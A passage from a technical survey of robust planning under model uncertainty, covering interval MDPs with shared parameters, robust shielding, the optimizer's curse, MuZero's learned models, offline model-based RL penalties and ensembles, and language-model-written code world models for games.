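Now suppose the designers know that all the tiles have the same surface and therefore share one slip rate. They can pool the 15,000 crossings and compute a single interval, whose upper limit is about 0.022. The guaranteed chance of crossing the walkway rises from 4 to 32 per cent, with no new data.

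All of this gain comes from pooling. Letting the opponent choose a different rate for each tile within the pooled interval would do no extra harm, because a higher slip rate is bad on every tile and the opponent would choose 0.022 every time.

The rectangular assumption makes the worst case too pessimistic when the same unknown quantity helps in one place and hurts in another. Suppose a steady wind blows along the robot's route. The robot completes the outward leg with probability 0.7 + w and the return leg with probability 0.9 − w, where w is between 0 and 0.2. A rectangular opponent can choose w separately for each leg, so it picks no wind on the way out and the strongest wind on the way back, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But the wind is the same on both legs, so the chance of success is never below 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. More trials would narrow the range for w and bring the two results closer,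 but the designers can remove the difference immediately by making the planner use the same w for both legs.

### Models with shared parameters

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* turns this reply into a general method. The designers write each transition probability as a formula with a few unknown parameters. In one example, a rover on Mars receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known for each position, while the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere.

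The method pools the data for all transitions that have the same formula and computes a confidence interval for each formula. It then keeps only the parameter values that fit all the intervals. Suppose the data put θ₁ between 0.8 and 0.9, and θ₂ between 0.5 and 0.6. Then at a position where both channels have weight ½, the chance must lie between 0.65 and 0.75, even if the rover has never been there.

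Planning directly with these linked parameters is NP-hard in general, so the method enlarges the set of models until it is rectangular. This can only make the guarantee weaker, never false. The paper tests three ways to do it:

- **By parameter.** Find the lowest and highest value of each θ, then let the parameters vary independently within those limits. This is quick, but it can lose information. If the average of θ₁ and θ₂ is known to within 0.01 but each could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the new set allows any average from 0.5 to 0.9.
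- **By formula.** Find the lowest and highest value of each formula over all the parameter values that fit the data. The result is an ordinary interval MDP with narrower intervals.
- **By state and action.** Let the opponent choose any parameter values that fit the data, but allow a different choice for each state and action. This gives the tightest bounds of the three, and the planner has to solve a small optimisation problem in every backup.

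In the main comparison, all methods used the same 100,000 simulated runs and a confidence of 99.9 per cent. The table gives the range that each method guaranteed for the value of the policy that was best in the true model. The aircraft and rover figures are probabilities, and the others are expected totals.

| Benchmark | States | Pooled intervals only | By parameter | By formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
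| Aircraft | 5,463 | 0.67–0.814 | 0.618–0.828 | 0.719–0.767 |
| Mars rover | 191,868 | 0–0.797 | 0.177–0.833 | 0.488–0.515 |
| Betting game | 13,500 | 14.4–65.3 | 25.8–28.7 | 25.8–28.7 |
| Engagement | 1,994 | 38.4–49.3 | 16.6–5,422 | 39.8–45 |
| Parallel betting | 151,556 | 13–110 | 25.4–31.7 | no result in 2 hours |

The baseline already pools data for identical formulas, so the improvement comes from combining different formulas, which was unnecessary for the walkway. For the rover, the guarantee rose from nothing to 0.488, and the calculation took 115 seconds instead of 92. Bounds by formula were the best compromise overall, but they require solving two optimisation problems for each distinct formula, and the large parallel betting model has 185,209 distinct formulas. Bounds by state and action were slightly tighter for the aircraft, at 0.725–0.761, but took 47 seconds to calculate instead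 of 6. For the rover, their calculation did not finish within two hours.

In a second experiment, the program chose its own runs. It planned optimistically and recomputed its policy whenever the number of trials of some action doubled. With the shared parameters, it needed up to ten times fewer runs to reach a given guarantee.

These gains depend on the formulas being right. Wrong formulas can sometimes be detected because no parameter values fit all the intervals. If the formulas are correct, this happens with probability no greater than the permitted risk, so a failure to fit is evidence against them, and the designers can go back to the plain intervals. But this check cannot detect that tiles with different fall rates have been pooled. Suppose one of the 50 tiles is icy and has a fall rate of 0.2. For a plan that crosses only that tile, the designers would wrongly guarantee a 97 per cent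 chance of success when the true chance is 80 per cent.

### Sites that change

Old data can mislead the planner after the environment changes. The updating intervals that Suilen and colleagues proposed in 2022 let designers cap how many imaginary trials the earlier data count as.

Suppose an action used to succeed 95 per cent of the time and now succeeds 5 per cent of the time. With a cap of 100, the next 100 trials lower an estimate of 0.95 to (95 + 5) / 200 = 0.50, and another 100 lower it to about 0.28. Without a cap, an estimate based on 10,000 old trials would fall only to 0.94 after the first 100 new ones. The drawback of the cap is that the estimate converges more slowly when the environment stays the same.

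The experimenters tested this on a chain of 30 states. The task is to reach the last state as quickly as possible. One action moves forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start, another has these probabilities reversed, and a third has even chances. With the best action, reaching the last state takes an average of about 69 steps. After 100 to 100,000 runs, the experimenters swapped the probabilities of the two unequal actions. A policy that kept using the old action would then need more than 10³⁷ steps on average.

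Of the three methods in this test, only the one with updating intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with lower caps. The other two used single estimates and UCRL's intervals, with similar caps. The test left out Hoeffding's intervals, whose guarantee assumes a fixed environment.

### Sites that vary from day to day

Sometimes designers expect a system to face many environments, each with its own probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a drone whose flights depend on the weather. Preparing for the worst possible weather could rule out almost every route, so they instead look for a performance level that the drone will reach on all but a small share of days.

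One method trains a policy on one group of sampled environments and checks it on another. For each environment in the second group, it builds an interval MDP from recorded runs and computes the policy's worst-case value. The lowest of these values becomes the performance guarantee. A separate statistical bound limits the chance that the policy will achieve a lower value in a new environment drawn in the same way.

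In the drone test, the second group contained 300 environments. The policy's guaranteed chance of completing its task was 0.710, and its true chance in the worst of the 300 was 0.711. With 99 per cent confidence, the policy would fall below its guarantee in no more than 2.7 per cent of new environments. It fell below in 0.3 per cent of 1,000 new environments. If the designers had known the policy's exact chance of success in each of the 300 environments, the limit would have been 1.5 per cent. The other 1.2 percentage points allow for intervals that miss the true probabilities.

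The designers can raise the guarantee by accepting more risk. Ignoring the 5 worst environments raises the limit on the risk to 5.2 per cent, and ignoring the 10 worst raises it to 7.5 per cent. These limits do not apply if the new weather comes from a different climate.

### Robust shielding

Worst-case planning can also protect a robot while it learns, without making all its decisions pessimistic. A shield blocks a learning program's actions when they are too dangerous. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from an interval MDP. Their shield uses worst-case probabilities only to limit the risk of breaking a safety rule, and the program can pursue its reward in any way that respects the limit.

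The shield needs the lowest risk the robot can achieve from each state under the worst probabilities. For states that do not already break the rule, this is

β(s) = min over a of [ max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · β(s′) ]

States that break the rule have β = 1. The robot starts with a violation budget, the largest acceptable chance of breaking the rule. Before each action, it assigns a budget to every possible next state. The worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its β, because the robot could not keep to a smaller budget from there.

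Suppose the robot may fall in at most 5 per cent of runs. The probability of falling on a tile is between 0.01 and 0.03, and after each tile the robot can leave the walkway safely. The worst-case risk of crossing one tile is therefore 0.03. If x is the risk budget left after a successful crossing, then 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × x = 0.05, which gives x = 0.0206. This is less than 0.03, so the robot cannot always attempt a second tile. It may still do so with a probability of about 0.69, because the shield limits the total risk of a random choice instead of allowing or forbidding each action.

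A shield that used the point estimate of 0.01 would let the robot cross five tiles. At the true fall rate of 0.02, the robot would then fall in 9.6 per cent of runs, nearly twice the 5 per cent limit. If the shield uses the interval instead, the robot's true risk stays below the limit even if it uses the whole budget.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe for every model in the set, and so is safe in the real environment when the true probabilities lie within the intervals. They also prove, under some further conditions, that the shield allows every safe policy if the β values are exact. An earlier shield for interval MDPs was safe but unnecessarily strict.

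If the designers don't know the support, they can again assume a p_min. Once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the outcomes seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome. With p_min = 0.01 and a single interval at 95 per cent confidence, an action that has always had the same result needs 368 trials to pass this test.

In experiments on simulated media streaming, a grid world and a game of Pacman, the researchers used between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action. Shields based on point estimates often broke the safety limit when sample sizes were small or moderate, although they earned high rewards. The robust shields kept to the limit but earned less until they had more data. In a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals from the smallest samples were so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit.

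The safety figures came from 15 test episodes in each of three training runs. Those are enough episodes to expose a badly unsafe shield but too few to confirm a small violation rate precisely, so the argument for the robust shield's exact limit depends on the proof. The experiments also relied on a simulator that could sample every action in every state. A team without such a simulator would have to collect its first data before the shield could protect the robot.

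## How planners exploit errors in neural models, and what limits it

Confidence intervals from counts require many observations of the same state and action. A neural network that predicts camera images or a robot's joint angles seldom gets the same input twice, so its designers cannot use counts to estimate the size of its errors. The planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates.

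### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner has ten options, each with a true value of 0.5. Its estimates are right on average, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages about 0.65. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when people take uncertain value estimates at face value and choose the option with the largest, that option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

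Exact rules reduce the overestimate by removing options. If only three of the ten options are legal, the highest estimate averages about 0.58, so the overestimate falls from 0.15 to 0.08. It disappears only when one legal option is left, because masking doesn't make the remaining estimates less noisy. The number of plans also grows quickly with the number of steps, even under strict rules. Three legal moves at each of ten steps make 59,049 plans. If all were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-looking plan would be overestimated by more than four standard deviations. Real plans share steps and therefore errors, which makes the overestimate smaller.

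The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler found this pattern in simulations, and it still held after they corrected their results in 2007. If one of the ten options were truly worth 0.9, the planner would almost always choose it and would overestimate its value by less than 0.01 on average.

The Bellman backup takes a maximum in every state, so the same bias can enter at every step and pass back to the values of earlier states. Murphy gives an example in which one action ends the task with a reward of 0 and another leads to a state with many further actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If there are ten such actions and the learner has tried each once, the highest reward it has seen averages about 1.44. The learner then prefers that state, whose true value is −0.1, to a certain reward of 0.

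Smith and Winkler use a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards a typical value, and pulls harder when the evidence is weak. For the delivery robot, suppose the designers count their experience with similar routes as 20 imaginary trials, 16 of them successful. The short route's estimate falls from 0.90 to 25/30, or 0.83, while the long route's stays at 0.85 because 20 extra trials hardly change a record of 400. The planner now takes the long route. How well the correction works depends on how accurately the designers judge what a typical route is like.

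Fresh trials of the chosen option would also expose an overestimate, since the planner did not use them to make its choice, but there may be too few of them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes this problem in matching refugees to places to live. About 30,000 records were enough to fit reasonable-looking predictive models, which forecast gains from better matching. Unbiased estimates that used only recorded outcomes, without a model, were too noisy to confirm or refute those gains. Because the biased forecast looked precise, it was more persuasive than it deserved to be.

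### Models that only have to predict values

MuZero's hidden states don't have to describe the game. The theory behind models of this kind is value equivalence, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if its Bellman updates are correct for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. Proper value equivalence is weaker and requires only that the model give every policy in the set its true long-run value, so the model can be wrong about everything else.

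If 85 per cent of parcels arrive whichever of two loading bays they leave from, and this holds under every policy in a given set, the model can treat the bays as one place. This saves network capacity that would otherwise be used to represent irrelevant details, such as the colour of the walls. Planning with the model is certain to find the best policy if the set contains every deterministic policy.

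The saving has three drawbacks. A model trained for one reward may be useless for another, because it may have merged places that differ only under the new reward. Designers also can't check its predictions against a map for errors, such as a position inside a wall, because its hidden states have no coordinates. Finally, the training data must cover whole sequences of actions. In Jiang's example, only a sequence made up entirely of right turns could reveal that the model was false.

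One repair is to train the predicted hidden state to match the one the network computes from the next real observation. Jiang warns that this can backfire when outcomes are random, because the network also learns which features to keep. Suppose a door on the site opens and closes at random. A hidden state that includes the door is hard to predict at every step. If the network drops the door, its predictions fail only when the robot gets there, so its training loss may be lower even though its plans are worse. In Go and the Atari game Breakout, Guei and colleagues varied the weights of this matching term and of a second term that makes hidden states decodable into images. Neither had a clear effect on playing strength.

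### Testing MuZero's model

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents with different random seeds on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. All three environments were deterministic. The researchers ran sequences of actions from states the agents had visited, in both the learned model and the real environment, and compared the total discounted rewards.

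For the policy that had collected its training data, the model was almost exact one or two steps ahead, but its error grew with each further step, up to the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The model was therefore not value-equivalent even for that policy.

He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in the pole task, and of 4 in the other two, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. They also tested models saved at one stage of training on the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In the two control tasks, early models were badly wrong about later, better policies. A planner using such a model can't identify those policies as good, however long it searches. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for policies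 to earn noticeably different rewards.

MuZero still plays well because it rarely searches where its model is worst. At each node of the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result so far, N counts visits, c is about 1.25, and π is the network's learned preference for the move. After 100 simulations, an untried move with a preference of 0.01 has a bonus of about 0.13. If the four moves in the landing task all had a preference of 0.25, each untried move would have a bonus of 3.1. A low preference therefore keeps a move out of the search unless its estimated value is very high. Since training fits the preferences to the agent's own past choices, the moves with high preferences are those the model was trained on most often.

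To measure this, He and colleagues gave every move the same preference and searched again. They also replaced the value network at the ends of branches with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model alone. This search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout, although it worked with the true simulator, and it had some success in the pole task. With the learned preferences restored, search did better than the preferences alone in the landing and pole tasks but not in Breakout. Random play tests the model more severely than MuZero's normal search does, so the experiment probably understates how well MuZero can plan. It does show that the learned preferences, besides saving time, limit how far the planner can exploit the model's errors.

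Guei and colleagues decoded the hidden states in the search trees back into boards. In Gomoku, a game won by placing five stones in a row, the trees contained moves onto occupied points and moves after the game was over. The share of positions past the end of the game was higher late in play and in larger trees. The predicted result stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end, so these positions did little harm. AlphaZero never searches past the end of a game because it has the exact end conditions.

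Averaging values over the search tree also removes some errors. In Go, where the model's values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, an average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single value. Averaging made no difference in Pong, where the errors were mostly in one direction. More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. One possible reason is that a larger search gives a planner more chances to find moves the model overestimates.

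### Running the model for fewer steps

A planner can limit the damage by using its model for only a few steps at a time. MBPO, which Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019, starts simulated runs from states in the recorded data instead of from the beginning of the task. It runs each for a few steps and trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps. If the model's total variation error is 0.01 per step, the probability that a run leaves the true path is at most 0.05 over 5 steps and at most 0.99 over 500. Luo and colleagues cite MBPO among the evidence that learning with a model takes less real data than learning without one.

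Something still has to account for the rewards after the run stops. The planner adds a learned estimate Q of the remaining value, so its target for an H-step run is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H · Q

With γ = 0.99, Q has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200. Short runs therefore replace errors in the model with errors in Q. The optimizer's curse affects Q too, because training keeps adjusting the policy towards actions with a high Q.

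A planner can also look less far ahead by using a lower discount factor. Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis analysed this in 2015. If the task has a discount factor γ_task, the planner uses a smaller γ, and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the resulting loss has two parts.

1. The planner ignores some later rewards. At most, these are worth R_max/(1 − γ_task) − R_max/(1 − γ).
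2. The planner may choose wrongly because of model error. By the simulation lemma, this costs at most twice the forecast error, or 2γεR_max/(1 − γ)².

A smaller γ increases the first part and decreases the second. With γ_task = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is smallest at γ = 0.96, a horizon of about 25 steps. In general, the best horizon under this bound is roughly 1/(4ε), or the task's own horizon if that is shorter. At ε = 0.001, this is the task's full 100 steps. These numbers are only a guide to the direction of the effect, because even at γ = 0.96 the bound allows a loss of up to 87 out of a possible 100.

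In the 2015 experiments, the best planning horizon also tended to grow as the learner had more data. The analysis also connects the horizon to the optimizer's curse. If the planner knows the immediate rewards and counts only those, errors in the transition probabilities can't change its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some model, so the planner has more opportunities to pick one because of an error.

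### Learning where the model is wrong

A single horizon is a poor fit for a model that is accurate in some places and not in others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the horizon depend on the state. They start with the distance W(s, a) between the model's predicted next state and the true one, which recorded data show directly when the environment is deterministic. The total expected error over the next h steps then follows a recursion much like the one for values:

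E(s, a, h) = W(s, a) + γ · average of E(s′, a′, h − 1)

A network can learn E(s, h), the expected model error over h simulated steps from state s, from recorded transitions by treating model error as a reward. The method estimates the value of s for each h from 0 to a maximum, and averages the estimates with weights proportional to e^(−E(s, h)/τ). A smaller τ makes the weights fall faster as expected error grows. With τ = 0.1 and expected errors of 0, 0.1 and 1 for zero, one and two steps, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0.

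One test used a grid of four rooms and a model that was perfect in three of them but predicted random positions in the fourth. A planner that always looked five steps ahead failed to converge. The adaptive method stopped simulating in the bad room and learned faster than a method without a model. It also beat the five-step planner when the model left out the walls, so a learned error estimate can reveal a wrong rule as well as wrong probabilities. However, the estimate reveals missing walls only after the robot has bumped into enough of them, whereas a correct map requires no collisions.

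The advantage disappeared when the model was still being trained, because the error estimate lagged behind the changes in the model. Xiao and colleagues restored it by training the model only on the half of the data with the smallest estimated errors. This left the difficult parts of the environment to be learned without a model. In the same tests, the best fixed horizon was a single step. All these results are averages of five runs.

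### Penalties and stopping rules

Offline planners have to learn from a fixed record of past runs and can't try anything new, so no later trial will correct an overestimate. Most of them train an ensemble of networks on the same record and treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of missing data. MOPO, a 2020 method by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, uses an uncertainty estimate u from such an ensemble to lower the reward:

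r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The penalty guarantees that no plan's penalised forecast exceeds its true value if u(s, a) is never smaller than the model's total variation error and λ is γ · V_max, where V_max is the largest possible value. Model error can add at most γ · u · V_max to the forecast at each simulated step, and the penalty subtracts that much. But with γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 per step, nearly as large as the maximum reward. Designers therefore use a much smaller λ, chosen by trial, and lose the guarantee.

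The choice of λ can change the plan. Suppose the robot's designers train an ensemble on random resamples of the route trials. Its estimates for the short route will average 0.90 with a standard deviation of about 0.095, and those for the long route will average 0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.018. With λ = 1, the penalised values are 0.81 and 0.83, so the planner takes the long route. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.85 and 0.84, so it takes the short one.

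MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues also published in 2020, ends a simulated run if two networks in the ensemble differ by more than a threshold, moving it to an absorbing state with a very low reward. This lets the planner use the model freely where the networks agree and strongly discourages it from going elsewhere. The user chooses this threshold instead of λ.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* compares methods on the 12 datasets of simulated walking and running robots in D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. MOPO averages 70.3, while CQL, a cautious method from 2020 that uses no model, averages 61.6. The best conservative planner in the comparison, VIPO from 2025, reaches 83.6.

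### Whether offline planners need pessimism

Penalties of this kind are a rough form of worst-case planning. A recent paper, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argues that offline planners do not need them. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, maximises the average value over the plausible models instead of the value under the worst one. The policy can also use its whole history to learn during the task which model is right, and adapt.

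The paper's simplest example has two slot machines and 100 plays. In the recorded data, the first machine pays half the time, and there is nothing about the second. A large penalty for uncertainty makes the planner stay with the first machine for all 100 plays. The Bayesian planner tries the second one for a while and keeps whichever is better. If it needs ten tries and the second machine pays 20 per cent of the time, it ends up with about 3 fewer wins than if it had stayed with the first. If the second machine pays 90 per cent of the time, it ends up with about 40 more. The argument depends on the planner being able to recover from a bad try, and a robot that tests an unknown ledge may have no second attempt.

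NEUBAY has no penalty to protect against overestimated values, so it uses long simulated runs instead. Longer runs reduce the weight of the learned value Q at the end, the main source of overestimation. A run stops when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the largest found anywhere in the recorded data. Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY doesn't penalize reaching this point. It uses Q there and continues as normal. In most tasks, the longest quarter of the runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, far more than the usual handful. The networks also rescale their internal features at each step, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. Without this rescaling, predicted states diverged after about ten steps.

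The paper compares NEUBAY with conservative planners on 33 datasets. In the D4RL Adroit tasks, a simulated hand manipulates objects, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. NeoRL has the same kinds of walking robots as D4RL but less varied data.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Best conservative planner | NEUBAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 83.6 (VIPO) | 80.1 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 73.3 (VIPO) | 64.7 |
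| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 28.1 (MoMo) | 21.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 64.9 (LEQ) | 28.8 |

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. These averages don't support dropping pessimism everywhere. They are also a little unfair to it as a test of the principle, because the rival methods differ in many other ways. More telling is what happened when the researchers changed one part of NEUBAY at a time:

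| Version of NEUBAY | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: no penalty, 100 networks | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| Penalty of 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| Penalty of 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Runs stop at the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| Runs stop at the 90th percentile of disagreement | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 | 59.8 |

A small penalty made little difference on D4RL locomotion, and a large one hurt performance. Stopping the runs early hurt it much more, because the policy then relied on badly overestimated values. Short runs keep model errors small but leave this overestimation, which penalties control, so the two belong together.

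The averages hide large differences between datasets. On one set of mediocre runs by a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. But on most datasets with poor recorded behaviour, heavy penalties made the results much worse, as the slot-machine example would suggest. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour but reasonable variety, and only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and little variety. It did worst in the mazes, where penalties lowered its score further, so a lack of pessimism doesn't explain its poor results there.

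The researchers tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment. This is common practice, and many of the rival results depend on it too, but a designer with only recorded data can't do it. They also gave NEUBAY the exact rule for when a task ends, so even this argument for trusting learned models relies on exact knowledge of the end conditions.

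A second Bayesian method applies caution at a different step. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their algorithm, PSPO, as free of pessimism and report better results than leading rivals on standard benchmarks. PSPO draws models at random from an ensemble to simulate steps. It weights each model T in proportion to e^(−βF(T)), where F(T) is the average squared difference between the current value estimates and the values implied by the model's predictions.

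This weighting favours models that agree with the current value estimates. Suppose the estimate for some action is 0.9, one model implies 0.9 and another implies 0.7. With β = 50, the first gets 88 per cent of the weight and the second 12 per cent. If the true value is 0.7, the weights favour the wrong model. Lin and colleagues prove that the weights, values and policy converge together under certain conditions, but this does not show that they match the real environment.

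PSPO's main protection is a different term, α · D_KL(π‖μ), which it subtracts from the reward at each step. The divergence D_KL(π‖μ) measures how far the policy π departs from a reference policy μ. If α is 0.1 and μ takes some action 1 per cent of the time, a policy that always takes that action loses 0.46 of reward per step. If μ never takes it, the penalty is infinite. PSPO therefore penalises unfamiliar behaviour rather than uncertainty in the model, and the effect is similar to that of MuZero's learned preferences.

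The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks from the labels, because both algorithms limit how far the planner relies on its model. NEUBAY stops simulating when the networks' predictions differ too much, and PSPO keeps the policy near a reference. The evidence against large penalties is good when the recorded behaviour is poor and failures do little harm. When failures do serious harm or the data cover few situations, the conservative methods still have better results and a better argument for using them.

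### Why agreement between networks is not a confidence interval

Nearly all these methods rely on disagreement within an ensemble, which is useful evidence of missing data. In the slot-machine example, the networks disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unseen machine as about the familiar one. But unlike a confidence interval, the spread of an ensemble's predictions has no stated chance of missing the true value.

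Suppose the robot has crossed a tile ten times without falling. The Clopper–Pearson interval for its chance of crossing safely runs from 0.69 to 1. If the designers instead train an ensemble on random resamples of those ten crossings, every resample contains only successes. All the members then predict 1, so their disagreement and the penalty are both 0. Adding members would not change this, because a larger ensemble gives a better measure of how much the training procedure's results vary, which can differ greatly from the error in their predictions.

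Networks of the same design, trained on the same data, also tend to make similar predictions where the data has gaps. If the robot has only driven down the middle of the walkway, all of them may predict that the edge is as safe as the middle. A planner that maximises the average forecast minus a penalty for disagreement makes this worse, because it passes over mistakes that only some of the networks make and is left with those they share. The optimizer's curse then applies to the penalised score.

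If the model predicts states that the planner can compare with a map, the planner can use the map to detect shared mistakes about which moves are possible, such as driving through a post. The comparison can't correct a shared error about how often the robot falls at the edge, so the designers would have to test for that.

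## When a language model writes the rules

The rules of many environments exist only as prose, which a planner cannot use directly. A language model can translate the prose into a code world model, a program that simulates the environment for the planner. CASSANDRA's program for its simulated businesses was partly written this way. Games allow a stricter test of such programs, because researchers can compare them with the true rules move by move.

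Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the text of a game's rules and records of five complete games. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, update the state, give the chances of random events such as dice rolls, detect the end of the game and score the result. For every recorded move, the researchers' software tested whether the program reproduced the next state, reward and legal moves. When a test failed, the software sent the model the error message and asked for a correction. The software kept several versions of the program, and usually chose to correct one that passed many tests or had received few corrections. This continued until a version passed every test or the software had called the model 500 times. Monte Carlo tree search then planned with the finished program, using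 1,000 simulations for each move.

### How well the programs play

The researchers tried ten games, five of them with hidden information. They invented four of the ten so that the model could not have seen code for them. For the five games without hidden information, they checked the finished programs on 10,000 further moves, from games in which each player either moved at random or planned with the true rules. The programs made no errors in four of the games and about 7 errors per 10,000 moves in backgammon.

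The planner then played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, and against a second tree-search planner that had the true rules. The table combines the games in which the planner moved first with those in which it moved second.

| Game | Wins against Gemini, out of 200 | Of these, by forfeit | Won / lost / drawn against the true-rules planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 drawn) | 0 | 0% / 0% / 100% |
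| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 48.5% / 51.5% / 0% |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 0 | 62.5% / 37.5% / 0% |
| Chess variant (invented) | 200 | 189 | 33.5% / 30% / 36.5% |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 7.5% / 92.5% / 0% |

A player forfeited by attempting an illegal move or crashing, and the players received no list of legal moves. The backgammon and chess results therefore mainly show that Gemini could not keep to the rules. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence of good planning, because the planner won nearly all of those games through play rather than by forfeit.

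In backgammon, the planner with the synthesized program lost more than nine games in ten, although Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as similarly good in every game. They do not identify the cause, which could be the few wrong moves or wrong probabilities for the dice. The tests they describe compare states, rewards and legal moves, so a program with the wrong dice probabilities could pass them all.

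### Hidden cards

In a card game, the planner also has to guess the other players' cards. The language model therefore writes an inference function, which proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards, that fits what the player has seen. To test the function, the software runs the proposed history through the game program and checks that the player would have seen the same things.

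This test checks whether a history is possible but not whether it is likely. In a poker game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the king knows that the opponent has one of the other two, each equally likely before any betting. An inference function that always proposed the queen would still pass the test. Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that knowing the possible histories already helps a great deal because there are so few of them.

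Results were uneven in games with hidden information. The planner beat Gemini in a bargaining game and in an invented game called Quadranto, and roughly matched or beat it in Leduc poker, a small poker game. The method failed on gin rummy, which has several stages of scoring. After 500 calls, the program still got about a quarter of the test moves wrong. The planner forfeited 94 per cent of its games against the planner that used the true rules, and it beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited almost every game.

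High accuracy did not ensure good play in Hand of War, another invented game. The program was right on 98 per cent of the test moves, yet its planner lost about 60 per cent of games to an opponent that moved at random, and won 33 per cent. Against Gemini it lost 118 games out of 200, 50 of them by forfeit. Tree search never makes an illegal move when its rules are exact, but it can if the program's list of legal moves contains a mistake.

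In those experiments, the records given to the language model showed the hidden cards. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which the records left those cards out. The tests could then check only whether the game program and inference function together reproduced what a player saw. In the bargaining game, the inference function passed every test during training but only 67 per cent of the tests on new games. The planner's average payoff fell from about 8.9 to 7.1, still slightly higher than Gemini's. In Hand of War the planner improved, winning about 62 per cent of its games against the random player. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that it improved because the model was free to choose a simpler description of the state.

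### A tie-break that random games seldom reach

A program can also pass every test because the sample games never reach the part it gets wrong. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, set up such a case with the invented chess variant, which has a five-by-five board and is won by capturing the enemy general. Games normally end in a draw at 100 moves, counting both sides, but Aguilar Martín added a tie-break that awards those games to the side with more material.

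The tie-break decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5 per cent. Games between tree-search planners reach the limit much more often, 43 per cent of the time in one set and 27.5 per cent in another. Aguilar Martín says the tie-break decides about half of these games, but that seems too high because it cannot decide a game that ends before the limit.

To measure how much the omission weakens a planner, Aguilar Martín wrote two versions of the game by hand, identical except that one lacked the tie-break. A planner using that version played 2,400 games against a planner using the full rules and averaged 0.404 points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. When both planners had the full rules, the average was 0.495. The difference is 0.091 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117).

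The faulty version was right about more than 98 per cent of the positions its planner visited. The few it got wrong were at the end of long games, where the tie-break determined the winner. A planner that scores a game reaching move 100 as a draw gives no credit for still having an extra piece at that point.

The same fault appeared when a language model wrote the program. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the tie-break. Ten were tested on samples of random games that happened to include a game decided by the tie-break, and all ten failed. Nine of the other ten passed every test. Their planners then scored 0.345, which was 0.154 lower than the 0.499 scored in the matching games with full rules on both sides.

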